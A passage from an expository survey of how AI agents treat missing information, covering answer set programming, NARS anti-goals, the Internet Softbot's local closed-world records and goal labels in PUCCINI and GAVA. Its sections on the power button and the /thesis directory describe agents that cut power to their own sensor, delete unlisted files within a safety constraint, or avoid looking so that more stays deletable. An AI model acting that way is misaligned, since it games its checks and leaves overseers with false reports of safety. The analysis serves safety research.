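Now failing to see a train counts as evidence that none is coming, provided that "clear_view" is itself based on evidence. If the programmer defines it by "clear_view ← not obstructed", a driver who hasn't noticed the building will conclude that her view is clear, and can again conclude that there is no train just because she doesn't see one.

An explicit "no" can also be out of date, as it was when the KGP robot concluded from its persistence rules that a leaking drum was sound. Gelfond gives a similar default for answer sets, under which a driver who saw an empty track and then waited five minutes would still conclude ¬train, although the track might no longer be empty.

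Slota and colleagues consider how to update the program just after a train has gone by. The fact "train" has to be removed, but if ¬train replaces it, the bus will cross, perhaps in front of a second train. They therefore want a way to withdraw a fact without asserting its opposite, so that the driver would go back to listening. A regulation in the Louisiana Administrative Code likewise requires a school bus driver at a crossing with several tracks to wait after a train has passed until certain that no other train, "possibly hidden by the first train", is approaching.

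### What to do when the answer is "unknown"

Leite's program has a separate action for "unknown", and so does the scholarship rule from the first section, which calls for an interview when the school can derive neither "eligible" nor "¬eligible". In the version in *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (2019), the school can derive that Mary is eligible. It can derive neither conclusion about Brit or David, so it interviews them.

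This rule can fail when the school knows only that one of two facts is true. Suppose students with high grades are eligible, students with fair grades are eligible if they belong to a minority, and students with neither high nor fair grades are ineligible. The school knows only that Mike's grades are fair or high. *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications* (2011) gives the two resulting answer sets. In one, Mike has high grades and is eligible, and in the other he has fair grades and gets an interview. The school doesn't know whether Mike is eligible, yet the program doesn't conclude that he should be interviewed, because it evaluates "not eligible" separately inside each answer set.

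Gelfond introduced epistemic specifications in 1991 to deal with such cases. They add two operators that look across all the answer sets. KF holds if F is true in every answer set, and MF holds if F is true in at least one. Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, write the interview rule as:

```
interview(S) ← not K eligible(S) ∧ not K ¬eligible(S)
```

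The program first computes the answer sets for the eligibility rules and then checks them together. Only one of the two includes the statement that Mike is eligible, and neither includes an explicit statement that he is ineligible, so both conditions hold and the interview appears in both final answer sets. Together, these answer sets are called a world view. *eclingo* (2020) presents a solver for such programs and uses the scholarship rules as an example.

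This K is weaker than knowledge in the sense used so far, because it isn't factive. It holds for whatever the program's rules and facts settle, including any false fact someone has entered.

The same problem can arise at the crossing. Suppose the road crosses only line 1, and a signaller radios that a train is coming on line 1 or line 2. With Leite's rules as written, the driver waits in one answer set and listens in the other. If the rules test K train and K ¬train instead, she listens in both answer sets.

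Gelfond also wrote a milder closed-world rule, "¬train ← not M train", which makes "train" false only if no answer set contains it. After the signaller's message, one answer set contains "train", so the bus doesn't cross. If the radio is broken and no message arrives, no answer set contains "train", so the rule yields ¬train and the bus crosses. The rule accounts only for possibilities that the program represents.

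The early definition of world views had a flaw that would matter for avoidance goals. The rule "p ← K p" gives an agent no independent reason to believe p, but Fandinno and colleagues report that the definition allowed two world views, one in which the agent believes nothing and one in which it believes p. If p is ¬leak, the robot could count as knowing there is no leak because it knows there is no leak. Gelfond tried for some years to fix the definition, gave up, and returned to it in 2011. Other researchers have since proposed several competing versions.

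An agent can act without finding out a missing fact if the action turns out well whether or not the fact is true. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) describes a system that works through both possibilities when a fact is missing. For example, when it is unclear whether a family's documents prove that it qualifies as a large family, the system works out what follows if they do and if they don't.

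Fandinno and colleagues give a planning example in which this works. An agent has to kill a turkey without knowing whether the turkey is alive or the gun is loaded. A plan is acceptable only if K ¬alive holds at the end. "Load, then fire" isn't acceptable, because the agent can't load a gun that is already loaded. "Fire, load, fire" works from all four possible starting states without the agent checking the gun or the turkey. Repairing the drum without inspecting it is the same kind of plan. It wastes effort in the storeroom, at 5 units against 3.5, but it would be the better plan if inspections took more than 3.5 units.

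### What strictness costs

Someone has to supply the negative facts, and there are usually far more of them than positive ones. A college with 2,000 students and 300 courses, where each student takes five, has 10,000 enrolments to record. Without the closed-world assumption, it would also need 590,000 entries for the courses that students don't take. If the class lists are reliable, those entries would take a lot of work and add almost no information. Lifschitz notes that programmers can mix the two approaches, stating explicitly that some atoms are false and treating others as false by default. A sensible program for the college's bus could therefore apply the closed-world assumption to enrolments but not to trains.

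Negative conclusions also need their own rules. In classical logic, "if a train is coming, there is noise" and "there is no noise" together imply that no train is coming. A program with the rule "noise ← train" and the fact ¬noise doesn't yield ¬train, because rules work in only one direction under answer set semantics. The programmer has to add "¬train ← ¬noise" and decide whether silence at that crossing is good enough evidence.

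The bigger problem is that a strict agent may never act. If the building hides the track and the driver can't hear well over the engine, she may listen and still not know whether a train is coming. Under Leite's rules, she will then keep listening indefinitely. Lifschitz describes a constraint, "← not A, not ¬A", that rules out ignorance by eliminating every answer set in which A is unknown. At the crossing, though, it would leave the driver with no answer set and so no action, not even listening.

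Goals that cover a whole period are even harder to meet. If the test requires ¬leak and the program has no default that the drum stays intact, a robot that can see the drum on only four of its hundred daily checks fails the other ninety-six, even if the drum never leaks. The designer can restore the default and accept some risk, or improve the robot's observation. The Georgia Department of Driver Services addresses part of the problem in advance by advising bus drivers to plan routes with the best possible view at crossings. Similarly, the storeroom's manager could move the drum to where the robot passes more often.

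## A learning agent that takes a missing signal as evidence

The school bus's program needed an explicit "no train", and a person had to write the rules for producing one. An agent that learns from experience can produce its own explicit negatives. If it expects an event and gets no signal of it, it records that the event didn't happen. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) uses such records to teach an agent how to prevent harm, and also shows that an agent with the goal "not hurt" can end up with a reason to do something that usually hurts it.

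Xu's agent is a small Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a type of general-purpose AI that Pei Wang of Temple University designed. NARS agents never assume that they have enough knowledge or computing time, and they can revise any of their beliefs about the world.

### Unknown and false as different values

In Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), the logic that NARS uses, a statement's truth value consists of two numbers. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement and w is the total amount of evidence, they are usually:

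```
frequency  = w⁺ / w
confidence = w / (w + 1)
```

Suppose an agent presses a button ten times and gets hurt once. The statement "hurt follows pressing" then has a frequency of 0.1 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After a hundred presses, ten of which hurt the agent, the frequency is still 0.1, but the confidence has risen to 0.99.

If the agent has no evidence about a statement, the statement's confidence is 0 and it is unknown. If all the evidence is negative, the frequency is 0 but the confidence is above 0, and the statement is false. NAL therefore doesn't make the closed-world assumption. A NARS agent that has never received information about a leak can't conclude from this alone that there isn't one.

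Here, though, a "false" statement is one that the agent's experience counts against, even if the statement matches the facts. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) grounds the truth of every statement in "nothing but the system's experience".

### The light and the button

Xu's example has a light, a button and an event called "hurt". The agent has two beliefs and a goal, each with a confidence of 0.99:

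```
(light, press) ⇒ hurt      frequency 0.7
press ⇒ ¬hurt              frequency 0.9
¬hurt!                     frequency 1.0
```

The arrow means "leads to", and the exclamation mark marks a goal. When the light is on, hurt follows 70% of presses. Across all presses, 90% lead to no hurt.

These figures are compatible if the light is rarely on. Suppose the agent has pressed the button 700 times, 100 of them with the light on. If 70 of those 100 presses hurt and none of the other 600 did, then 630 of the 700 presses, or 90%, did not hurt.

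The goal "¬hurt!" is the usual way to tell a NARS agent to avoid hurt. A sensible agent would leave the button alone when the light is on, and would have no reason to press it when the light is off. But a NARS agent reasons backwards from its goals. If A leads to C and C is a goal, A becomes a goal too. Pressing usually leads to ¬hurt, so pressing becomes a goal, with a frequency of 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9.

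When the light comes on, the agent also has a reason not to press, but that reason has a frequency of only 0.7. Xu concludes that the agent may press anyway. It would then be pressing to avoid hurt in a situation where pressing usually causes it.

The agent goes wrong partly because an average over all presses outweighs its belief about the current situation. A designer could fix that part by making the agent prefer its most specific belief. But in the example with 700 presses, the agent would still press whenever the light was off, because none of those presses led to hurt. Leaving the button alone might work just as well, but an agent using the backward rule never compares the two options.

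### Pursuing "no hurt" and avoiding hurt

Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity in "¬hurt!". NAL defines a goal G as an event that leads to D, where D stands for the agent's overall desired state. A negated goal could therefore mean either of two things:

```
(¬G) ⇒ D      pursue the absence of G
G ⇒ (¬D)      avoid G
```

If the agent pursues the absence of hurt, anything that leads to that absence becomes worth doing, including pressing a button for no reason, whereas an agent that avoids hurt only has a reason to stay away from things that lead to it. NAL had no definition of ¬D, so Xu adds one and calls an event to be avoided an anti-goal, written "hurt¡" with an inverted exclamation mark. Anti-goals have their own backward rule: if A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, then A becomes an anti-goal.

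With "hurt¡" instead of "¬hurt!", the belief about the light makes pressing under the light an anti-goal, so the agent doesn't press. Because the general belief about pressing concerns ¬hurt, it no longer gives the agent a direct reason to press. With the light off, the agent does nothing, which is the default for a NARS agent without sufficient reason to act. Xu contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward even if all the expected rewards are negative.

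An event can also be neither a goal nor an anti-goal. If the agent has no evidence about whether an event is desirable, its attitude to the event has a confidence of 0, as an unknown statement does.

The paradox may survive the repair in a weaker form, although Xu doesn't discuss this. In NAL, "press ⇒ ¬hurt" with a frequency of 0.9 is equivalent to "press ⇒ hurt" with a frequency of 0.1. The anti-goal rule turns the latter into a very weak anti-goal to press, and another of Xu's rules converts an anti-goal into a goal by swapping the positive and negative evidence. The result is again a goal to press, with a frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of about 0.1 instead of 0.88.

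*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) combines frequency and confidence into one score with the formula 0.5 + confidence × (frequency − 0.5), where a score of 0.5 means there is no reason either way. The goal to press scores 0.85 under the old convention and 0.54 with the anti-goal. Whether the agent would press needlessly then depends on how high the designer sets the threshold for acting.

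### Learning what prevents hurt

Anti-goals mostly hold an agent back, but avoiding harm sometimes requires action. In Xu's example, a machine overheats in hot conditions unless someone turns on a fan. Xu therefore adds an operation called "prevent". If hurt is an anti-goal, then prevent(hurt) is a goal. The agent finds out which actions prevent an event by comparing what happens with and without them:

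```
if    (C and A)     ⇒ ¬R
and   (C and not A) ⇒ R
then  (C and A)     ⇒ prevent(R)
```

In the fan example, C is the hot conditions, A is turning on the fan, and R is overheating. The rule also includes the comparison missing from the paradox. If, with the light off, no hurt occurs whether or not the agent presses, the second condition fails and the agent doesn't learn that pressing prevents anything.

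Xu tested the rules in four small simulations:

| What happens after the light comes on | What the agent starts with | What it derives | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | food! | press! | Presses |
| Pressing brings hurt | hurt¡ | press¡ | Doesn't press |
| Hurt comes unless the agent presses | hurt¡ | press! | Presses |
| Food comes unless the agent presses | food! | press¡ | Doesn't press |

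Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the agent chose at random whether to press the button, which let it sample both options. For the other 80, it chose by its own reasoning. A separate score went up by one for each food and down by one for each hurt. In all four cases, the agent derived what Xu expected. After the random phase, the score kept rising in the food cases and nearly stopped falling in the hurt cases.

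These results show little more than that the rules work together in a running program. Xu describes the cases as deliberately minimal. The beliefs that the agents learn in them have a frequency of 1.0, so no agent had to weigh 0.7 against 0.9 as in the paradox. Xu also reports no run with the old goal "¬hurt!", so the results don't show whether an agent with that goal would press under the light.

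Xu finds some indirect support in an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues. Participants learned to act for a reward or hold back to avoid a punishment more readily than they learned to act to avoid a punishment or hold back for a reward. The two harder tasks correspond to the last two rows of the table, where Xu's agent has to learn from something that didn't happen. But Xu acknowledges that Guitart-Masip and colleagues explain the difference by a very different mechanism.

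### How the agent observes that nothing happened

The agent in the third row needs to observe "¬hurt", although it has no sensor for the absence of hurt. Xu describes how it learns to press:

1. The agent learns that hurt follows the light, at first with a confidence of 0.67.
2. The light comes on again, so the agent expects hurt.
3. The agent happens to press the button, and no hurt arrives. It records "¬hurt" as an observation with a confidence of 0.5.
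4. It connects pressing under the light with ¬hurt. The confidence of this belief is only 0.31 at first, but repetition strengthens it.
5. It compares these occasions with those on which it didn't press and hurt followed, and concludes that pressing prevents hurt.
6. Since hurt is an anti-goal, preventing it is a goal, so the agent presses whenever the light comes on.

Step 3 turns a missing signal into an explicit negative, which is often reasonable. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a study of how people learn from absences, gives a Bayesian analysis in which what a learner should infer from an absence depends on how strongly it expected that absence. An agent learns little from the absence of hurt if it had no reason to expect any, but it learns more if it has just seen the light. The step also depends on the completeness condition: it is sound only if the agent would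 have received a signal had the event occurred. Moore's conclusion that he has no older brother depends on the same kind of condition.

Another practical problem is how long to wait before deciding that a signal is missing. Hammer discusses this for OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS for practical use that doesn't wait at all. As soon as the light comes on, it adds a little negative evidence to the belief that hurt follows. If hurt then arrives, it adds enough positive evidence to outweigh the negative. Hammer and Lofthouse call this the "Assumption of Failure" in *OpenNARS for Applications*.

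This method avoids guessing a deadline, but it assumes an event is absent until a signal arrives, as did the rule "¬train ← not train", which let the bus cross when the driver had no information. The program is more cautious than that rule because it assumes absence only for events it has learned to expect, and because one missing signal changes a belief only slightly. But if something regularly blocks the signal, the program will keep adding negative evidence even if the event happens every time.

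### A button that blocks the signal

Xu doesn't consider actions that interfere with a sensor. The following example is an inference from Xu's rules and doesn't come from the paper.

Suppose a storeroom has a pipe that leaks briefly whenever the pressure gets too high. A warning light comes on just before the leak, and a floor sensor then sends the signal "leak". The agent has "leak" as an anti-goal and can press one button. In one version of the storeroom, the button closes a valve, which stops the leak. In the other, it cuts power to the floor sensor for a minute.

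| After the warning light | Valve button: the pipe | Valve button: the signal | Power button: the pipe | Power button: the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent presses | Stays dry | None | Leaks | None |
| The agent doesn't press | Leaks | "leak" | Leaks | "leak" |

The two signal columns are identical. If the light and the random presses also come at the same times, the agent receives the same information in both versions, so it would form the same beliefs, including that pressing prevents leaks. With the power button, it would cut the sensor's power whenever the light came on, and the pipe would leak every time.

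An agent with both buttons might even prefer the wrong one. Suppose the valve sticks one time in ten, but cutting the power always works. If the agent has tried each button equally often and learned about them separately, it will believe that the valve button prevents 90% of leaks and the power button prevents all of them. OpenNARS for Applications chooses the operation that scores highest on Hammer's formula, so it would cut the power.

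Unlike the robot that stayed away from the solvent drum, this agent would pass a goal test that required ¬leak, because it has an explicit, well-supported belief that there is no leak. It also hasn't chosen to stay ignorant, since as far as its evidence goes, the power button works.

A broken sensor can also undermine passive avoidance. If the floor sensor is broken during the random phase, an agent that sometimes causes a leak by dropping a drum won't learn the connection from the sensor, so dropping a drum never becomes an anti-goal.

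### When blocking the signal is harmless

If "hurt" means a sensation, such as pain, an action that blocks the signal does prevent hurt. A painkiller works this way, and an agent that learned to take one would correctly believe that it prevents hurt. The word "hurt" in Xu's example fits this reading well. But if "hurt" means an event outside the agent, such as a leak or damage to its body, the signal is only evidence of the event, and blocking the signal hides the harm from the agent without removing it.

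NARS's definition of truth doesn't make this distinction. According to *A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* (2022), a truth value in NAL measures how well a statement agrees with the system's experience, not with facts in the world. By that standard, the agent with the power button has made no mistake, because "¬leak" accurately summarises what it experienced after pressing the button, even though the owner of the storeroom wanted a dry floor.

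The agent's own measure of success wouldn't reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues measure satisfaction by comparing an event's truth value with its desire value, the degree to which the system wants the event. If the agent wants no leak and believes there is none, it will count as satisfied even if the floor is wet.

A fifth case in Xu's simulations could expose this failure, because the score counts each hurt separately from the agent's goals. The four existing cases can't show it, since the agent's signal and the hurt always occur together. The new case could have a button that blocks the signal while the score still counts hurts. If the inference above is right, the agent would learn to press the button, and its score would keep falling.

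### Checking that the signal could have arrived

NAL already has a suitable value, "unknown", for a leak that the agent couldn't have detected. If the sensor has no power, the missing signal should add no evidence. The agent would then have nothing to connect pressing with ¬leak, and the contrast from which it learned "prevention" would disappear. One way to do this is to send the sensor a test signal each time and count a missing "leak" as evidence only if the sensor responds. The agent would learn more slowly, because it would ignore some real successes that occurred while the sensor was down.

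*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule to agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent uses the rule to decide whether to accept a user's correction, such as a claim that a mug isn't in a drawer. It accepts that claim only if it has inspected the drawer, the simulation has returned a complete list of the visible contents, and the mug isn't on the list. It concludes nothing about whether the mug is somewhere else. This works well in ALFWorld because the simulation always provides a complete list when the agent opens a container, but a floor sensor's readings aren't guaranteed to be complete.

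The record also has to be complete about the thing being asked, as Min and colleagues spelled out in some of their prompts. A full log of the floor sensor's signals shows whether the sensor sent a signal, but not whether the pipe leaked.

There doesn't yet seem to be a published reply to Xu, and other recent work on NARS has had different aims. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a language for programming NARS agents. The language covers goals and procedures but not the highest level of NAL, which deals with self-monitoring and introspection and is probably where a check on the agent's own sensors would belong. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems into the formal language of NARS and keeps a translation only if running it gives the expected answer. This test can catch faulty translations, but an agent with a power button could reach its false belief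 by applying every rule correctly.

A second source of evidence might help the agent correct itself. If it knew that puddles come from leaks and drove through a puddle after cutting the power, it would gain evidence that the pipe had leaked. Wang and colleagues also describe an operation that lets a NARS agent lower its confidence in one of its own beliefs, which it could use on "¬leak" whenever the sensor was off. But it would first have to learn that the button affects the sensor, and it can't learn that from the light, the button and the missing signal. The random phase makes such buttons easy to find, because an agent that tries everything to learn what prevents leaks will also try whatever switches off its sensors.

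## Software agents that must find out before they act

The agent with the power button counted a missing signal as evidence without checking that the signal could have arrived. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Washington built agents that made a similar check. These agents, which worked on Unix computers and the early internet, recorded where their information was complete and treated a missing fact as false only there. The group also tried to define what it means for such an agent to do no damage, but one of its definitions protects only what the agent knows about.

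The group's main agent was the Internet Softbot, short for "software robot". Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe how it handles the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". If the softbot knows of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it can't conclude that there is only one, because it knows very few of the people on the internet. It therefore runs a command that lists every Mitchell there. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. It also records that it now knows all the Mitchells at CMU.

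### What a directory listing lets the agent conclude

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for the softbot. Like the program for the school bus, XII distinguishes true, false and unknown. It treats a fact missing from its model of the world as unknown by default, so it has to represent false facts explicitly.

Storing them one by one isn't possible. Suppose XII runs `ls -a`, a Unix command that lists every file in a directory, on a directory called /tex, and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex. It has also learned that foo isn't in /tex, and neither is a file with any other name. The number of such negative facts is infinite. XII stores the two positive facts in its model and adds one record to a separate database:

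```
LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))
```

LCW stands for local closed-world information, a record that the agent knows every true instance of one kind of fact. LCW(Φ) means that, for any values of the variables in Φ, if the resulting statement is true in the world, it is in the agent's model. This is the completeness condition restricted to one kind of fact, in this case which files are in /tex.

To answer a question, XII looks for the fact in its model. If the fact isn't there, XII checks whether one of its LCW records covers the question:

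| Question | Is the fact in the model? | Does a record cover it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | Yes | Yes | True |
| Is foo in /tex? | No | Yes | False |
| Is foo in /papers? | No | No | Unknown |

Golden and colleagues point out that, although the second answer looks like closed-world reasoning, the agent gives it without assuming anything about /tex, because it has carried out an action that supplies complete information. Without the "-a", `ls` omits files whose names begin with a dot, so an agent that added the same record after a plain `ls` would wrongly conclude that those files don't exist.

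The records also prevent a planner from meeting a goal about "all files" by not knowing of any. Suppose the goal is to write-protect every file in /tex. Older planners replaced such a goal with a list of goals, one for each file they knew about, so a planner that knew of no files in /tex would have nothing to do. XII can instead list the directory to get an LCW record, then protect each file it finds. It can also use a single command that acts on every file in the directory, without needing to know which files are there.

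### How the agent loses a record

Listing a directory only adds to what XII knows, but actions that change files can make a record false. Suppose XII has recorded that it knows the length of every file in /papers. If it compresses one of them, that file's length becomes unknown and the record is no longer true. Golden and colleagues call this information loss. Moving a new file into /papers, which they call domain growth, can also make the record false, because XII may not know the new file's length. Moving a file out leaves the record true, because XII still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

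When a later step in a plan relies on a record, XII looks for a way to keep the record true. It can postpone the compression until after that step, or measure the new file's length. If the record covers only PostScript files, XII can also make sure the new file isn't one.

A local closed-world (LCW) record can't include exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, object that if a single instance becomes unknown, the agent has to discard the whole record. Suppose an agent knows that a.ps is the only PostScript file in /tex, and then a drawing named fig appears there in an unknown format. The agent can no longer rule out other PostScript files. Their planner can record that there are none "except a.ps and possibly fig". Discarding too much is at least a cautious mistake, since it turns "false" into "unknown" and the agent has to list the directory again.

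Golden and colleagues wanted the records mainly to save effort. They gave the softbot 22 file-handling problems, of which 13 had a solution, and compared its performance with and without LCW:

| | With LCW | Without LCW |
|---|---|---|
| Plans examined | 420 | 3,707 |
| Steps executed | 55 | 724 |
| Processor time in seconds | 109 | 966 |

Without the records, the softbot ran out of time on eight of the problems. An agent looking for a file that doesn't exist can stop once it knows that it has seen every file. Until then, it can always look somewhere else or search the same place again. On a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, the softbot executed 55 steps with the records and 140 without them.

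The savings come from a rule that XII shouldn't observe anything a record already covers. This makes a false record hard to correct, because the agent won't make the observation that would reveal the mistake. XII avoids the problem by assuming that its information is correct and that nobody else changes the files while it works. The softbot relaxes this assumption by giving its beliefs and records expiration times, so it eventually has to look again.

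### A constraint that protects only known files

Etzioni and Weld recognised that a good planner could be dangerous. If a user told the softbot to reduce disk use below 90%, it might delete irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. They wanted the softbot to refuse destructive changes and to be tidy, for example by recompressing files after searching them.

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the same two researchers turned these ideas into constraints on plans, called "dont-disturb" and "restore". To stop the softbot from deleting files that aren't on a backup tape, a user could write:

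```
dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))
```

The part in brackets means that f is on tape or f is a file. Once the softbot deletes f, f is no longer a file, so the statement remains true only if f is on tape.

To define the constraint in general, let w₀ be a description of the world before the plan and wⱼ a description after the plan's jth action. Cθ is the statement C with particular names in place of its variables, and ⊨ means "entails". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action and every choice of names:

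```
if w₀ ⊨ Cθ then wⱼ ⊨ Cθ
```

Every instance of C that holds at the start must therefore hold throughout the plan. Under the looser "restore", the agent may change the condition temporarily but must put it back by the end, unless the user's goal requires the change.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state. On that assumption, w₀ entails every true instance of C, so the tape constraint covers every file on the disk. In their article on the softbot, they describe the safety ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented.

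The softbot has incomplete information, which leaves a gap in the formula. (This argument is an inference and doesn't come from Weld and Etzioni.) Suppose the softbot has to free some disk space and has never listed a directory called /thesis, which contains 40 files, 25 of them on tape. If w₀ describes only what the softbot knows, it doesn't entail that any of the other 15 is a file or is on tape. The "if" part of the formula is then false for each of those 15, so the formula holds whatever happens to them. The softbot can delete the whole directory with `rm -r /thesis` and still comply with the constraint.

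Dropping the closed-world assumption doesn't help here. A closed-world agent would believe that /thesis was empty, while the softbot would treat its contents as unknown. But the constraint covers only statements that w₀ entails, and neither agent's w₀ entails that /thesis contains a file.

Listing the directory as the first step of the plan doesn't solve the problem either, because w₀ describes what the softbot knew before the plan began. The softbot could list the 40 files, delete them all, and still comply. If a designer fixed this by protecting files from the moment the softbot discovered them, the softbot would have a reason not to list the directory, since each file it found might be one more that it couldn't delete. The storeroom robot that compared costs had the same kind of reason to stay out of the drum's aisle.

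A better repair is to require local closed-world (LCW) information before any deletion. The softbot may delete files from a directory only if it has a current LCW record of the directory's contents. This record guarantees that the softbot's model includes every file in the directory, so the tape constraint applies to any file the softbot could delete there, including files it found during the plan.

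| What the softbot has done | Files it may delete under the formula | Files it may delete with the LCW requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Never listed /thesis | 40 | 0 |
| Listed /thesis during the plan, but not checked the tape | 40 | 0 |
| Listed /thesis before the plan, but not checked the tape | 0 | 0 |
| Listed /thesis and checked the tape before the plan | 25 | 25 |

The softbot needs complete information about the files but not about the tape. If it doesn't know that a file exists, the original formula lets it delete the file. If it knows that the file exists but not whether there is a backup, it can't derive that the statement will still hold after the deletion, so it has to leave the file alone.

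Two practical problems remain. A listing covers one directory, but `rm -r` also deletes everything in the subdirectories, so the softbot would need a record for each of those too. And on a shared computer, someone might save a new file in /thesis after the softbot has listed it. Deleting the 25 files by name would be safer than clearing the directory with a single command, because it would delete a new file only if that file had replaced an old one of the same name.

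### Finding out without changing the answer

Requiring the agent to know something can create a different problem, because an agent can sometimes make a question easier to answer by changing the world. Golden and colleagues mention that deleting every file in /tex gives XII complete information about the directory, whatever it knew before. If the goal were only to know what is in /tex, deleting the files would achieve it, and the agent could truthfully report that the directory was empty.

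Keith Golden addressed this problem in PUCCINI, the successor to XII. Golden, in *Leap Before You Look* (1998), describes three labels for goals in SADL, the planner's language for actions and goals:

- **satisfy(P)** requires the agent to make sure, by any means, that P is true at the end, and to know that it is. With a variable in place of the truth value, as in satisfy(P, tv), it becomes a question, and the agent must know at the end whether P is true.
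- **initially(P, tv)** requires the agent to know by the end whether P was true when it received the goal. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, introduced this label.
- **hands-off(P)** forbids the agent to change whether P is true.

Suppose a user wants to know whether myfile is in the directory tex. If the goal is satisfy(in.dir(myfile, tex), tv), the agent could move myfile into tex and report that it is there, knowing that the answer is correct. If the goal uses "initially" instead, moving the file first would only obscure where it had been, so the agent has to find out whether it is in tex before moving it. "Hands-off" forbids moving the file, but an agent that does nothing also complies with it.

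| Goal | Can the agent pass without finding out? | Can it change P and then report the new value? | Can it leave P changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfy(P, tv) | No | Yes | Yes |
| initially(P, tv) | No | No | Yes |
| hands-off(P) | Yes | No | No |
| initially(P, tv) and hands-off(P) | No | No | No |

The right label depends on whether the user wants a result or an answer. If the storeroom's owner wants the floor to be dry, satisfy(¬leak) is a sensible goal, and so is repairing the drum to achieve it. Under "hands-off", the robot couldn't cause a leak, but it couldn't repair one either. If the owner wants to know whether the supplier delivered a leaking drum, the goal should use "initially", because the drum's condition after a repair doesn't show whether it was leaking when it arrived.

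Combining "initially" and "satisfy" gives a version of "restore". The agent must learn P's starting value, may change P in the meantime, and must return it to that value by the end. Under the 1994 definition, a softbot that didn't know a file was compressed wouldn't have to recompress it, for the same reason that it didn't have to spare the files in /thesis. The SADL version avoids this gap by requiring the agent to learn the starting value.

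Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, argues that any question about something that can change must specify when to sample its value and when the user wants the answer. He also describes how an agent can meet an information goal by giving too much information. In his example, a user wants a file listing everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line, to block their mail. If the goal requires only that each of those senders be in the file, the agent could meet it by listing everyone who has ever written to the user. Golden therefore adds a strict form of the goal, under which a sender appears in the file if and only if that person sent such a message.

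Golden also reports that the softbot's language never represented copying accurately, and that commands such as `tar`, which bundles files into an archive, were "out of the question". Under the tape constraint, a softbot that needed to back up /thesis before deleting it would therefore have had trouble working out that an archive preserved the files' contents.

These goals work only if the agent's information is correct, and PUCCINI assumes it is. They apply to the fact itself, not to the sensor that reports it, so they offer little protection if an agent can tamper with the sensor.

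### Acting first and checking afterwards

Requiring an agent to know in advance that every action will work would be too strict. Suppose an agent has to find out whether 31-24-15 opens a safe. The obvious way is to dial it. But many planners of the time required an agent to know that an action would have the intended effect before carrying it out, a rule Golden traces to Moore. Under that rule, the agent could dial the number only if it already knew the answer.

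PUCCINI can act on an assumption and check it later. Suppose it has to compress a file called aips.tex and plans to run a command that compresses everything in /papers. The command will compress aips.tex only if the file is in /papers. PUCCINI could look first, or move the file there first. It could also run the command and then look, in which case it adds a verification link to the plan. The link commits PUCCINI to confirming the assumption with a later observation, and to not moving the file until then.

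The check must be an observation, for the same reason that "initially" rules out changing the fact. If PUCCINI moved aips.tex into /papers after running the command, the file would be in the right place but still uncompressed. Until the check succeeds, PUCCINI treats the result as unknown and delays any action that requires it.

Printing was a long-standing problem for the softbot. The Unix command `lpr` sends a document to the printer but gives no information about the print job, so the agent can find out whether the job exists only by running a second command, `lpq`, afterward.

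Golden tested PUCCINI on ten tasks, such as displaying every web page that two researchers' home pages both link to. The full version solved all ten. A version that could check an assumption only by the same action that relied on it solved eight, and a version without verification links solved two. Golden concedes that the last comparison isn't entirely fair, because he had written the descriptions of common commands with verification links in mind. XII, which had its own command descriptions, solved four of the seven tasks he could give it. On the tasks PUCCINI could solve without verification links, adding them hardly changed the number of plans it examined. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the printing example shows that an agent that has to check everything beforehand can't achieve some goals.

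Checking afterwards makes sense when a wrong assumption does little harm. Golden notes that trying every combination would be a bad idea if the safe had an alarm. Deleting a file and then checking the tape for a backup would be worse, since the agent might find that the file was gone for good. In PUCCINI, a designer could prevent this by making the backup a condition for running the delete command. The planner can postpone checking whether a command will have a particular effect, but it has to establish the conditions for running the command first.

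### A text agent that checks corrections

GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration), the 2026 method from *Knowing When to Yield*, also depends on complete listings. In ALFWorld, it requires a complete list of a drawer's contents before accepting that a mug isn't there. That list serves the same purpose as an LCW record. When the evidence doesn't settle a user's claim, the agent can accept it, reject it, inspect the place or ask the user for clarification.

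GAVA chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.5 and either kind of mistake has a loss of 1. Accepting and rejecting then both have an expected loss of 0.5. In the method's basic setting, asking has a loss of 0.25 and inspecting has a loss of 0.10, so the agent inspects.

In one task, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user claims that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, so not seeing a saltshaker isn't yet evidence that the claim is false. It opens the cabinet, gets a complete list of the contents, a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

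The first test used 972 corrections, half true and half false, from 162 starting points. GAVA judged all of them correctly, but so did a policy of always inspecting, and at these prices GAVA inspects whenever it can. The results are more informative when the agent loses part of the method:

| Version | Share of claims it resolved | Accuracy on those claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAVA | 100% | 100% |
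| Can't infer absence from a complete list | 50% | 100% |
| Can't open closed containers | 85.9% and 77.3% in two groups of tasks | 100% |

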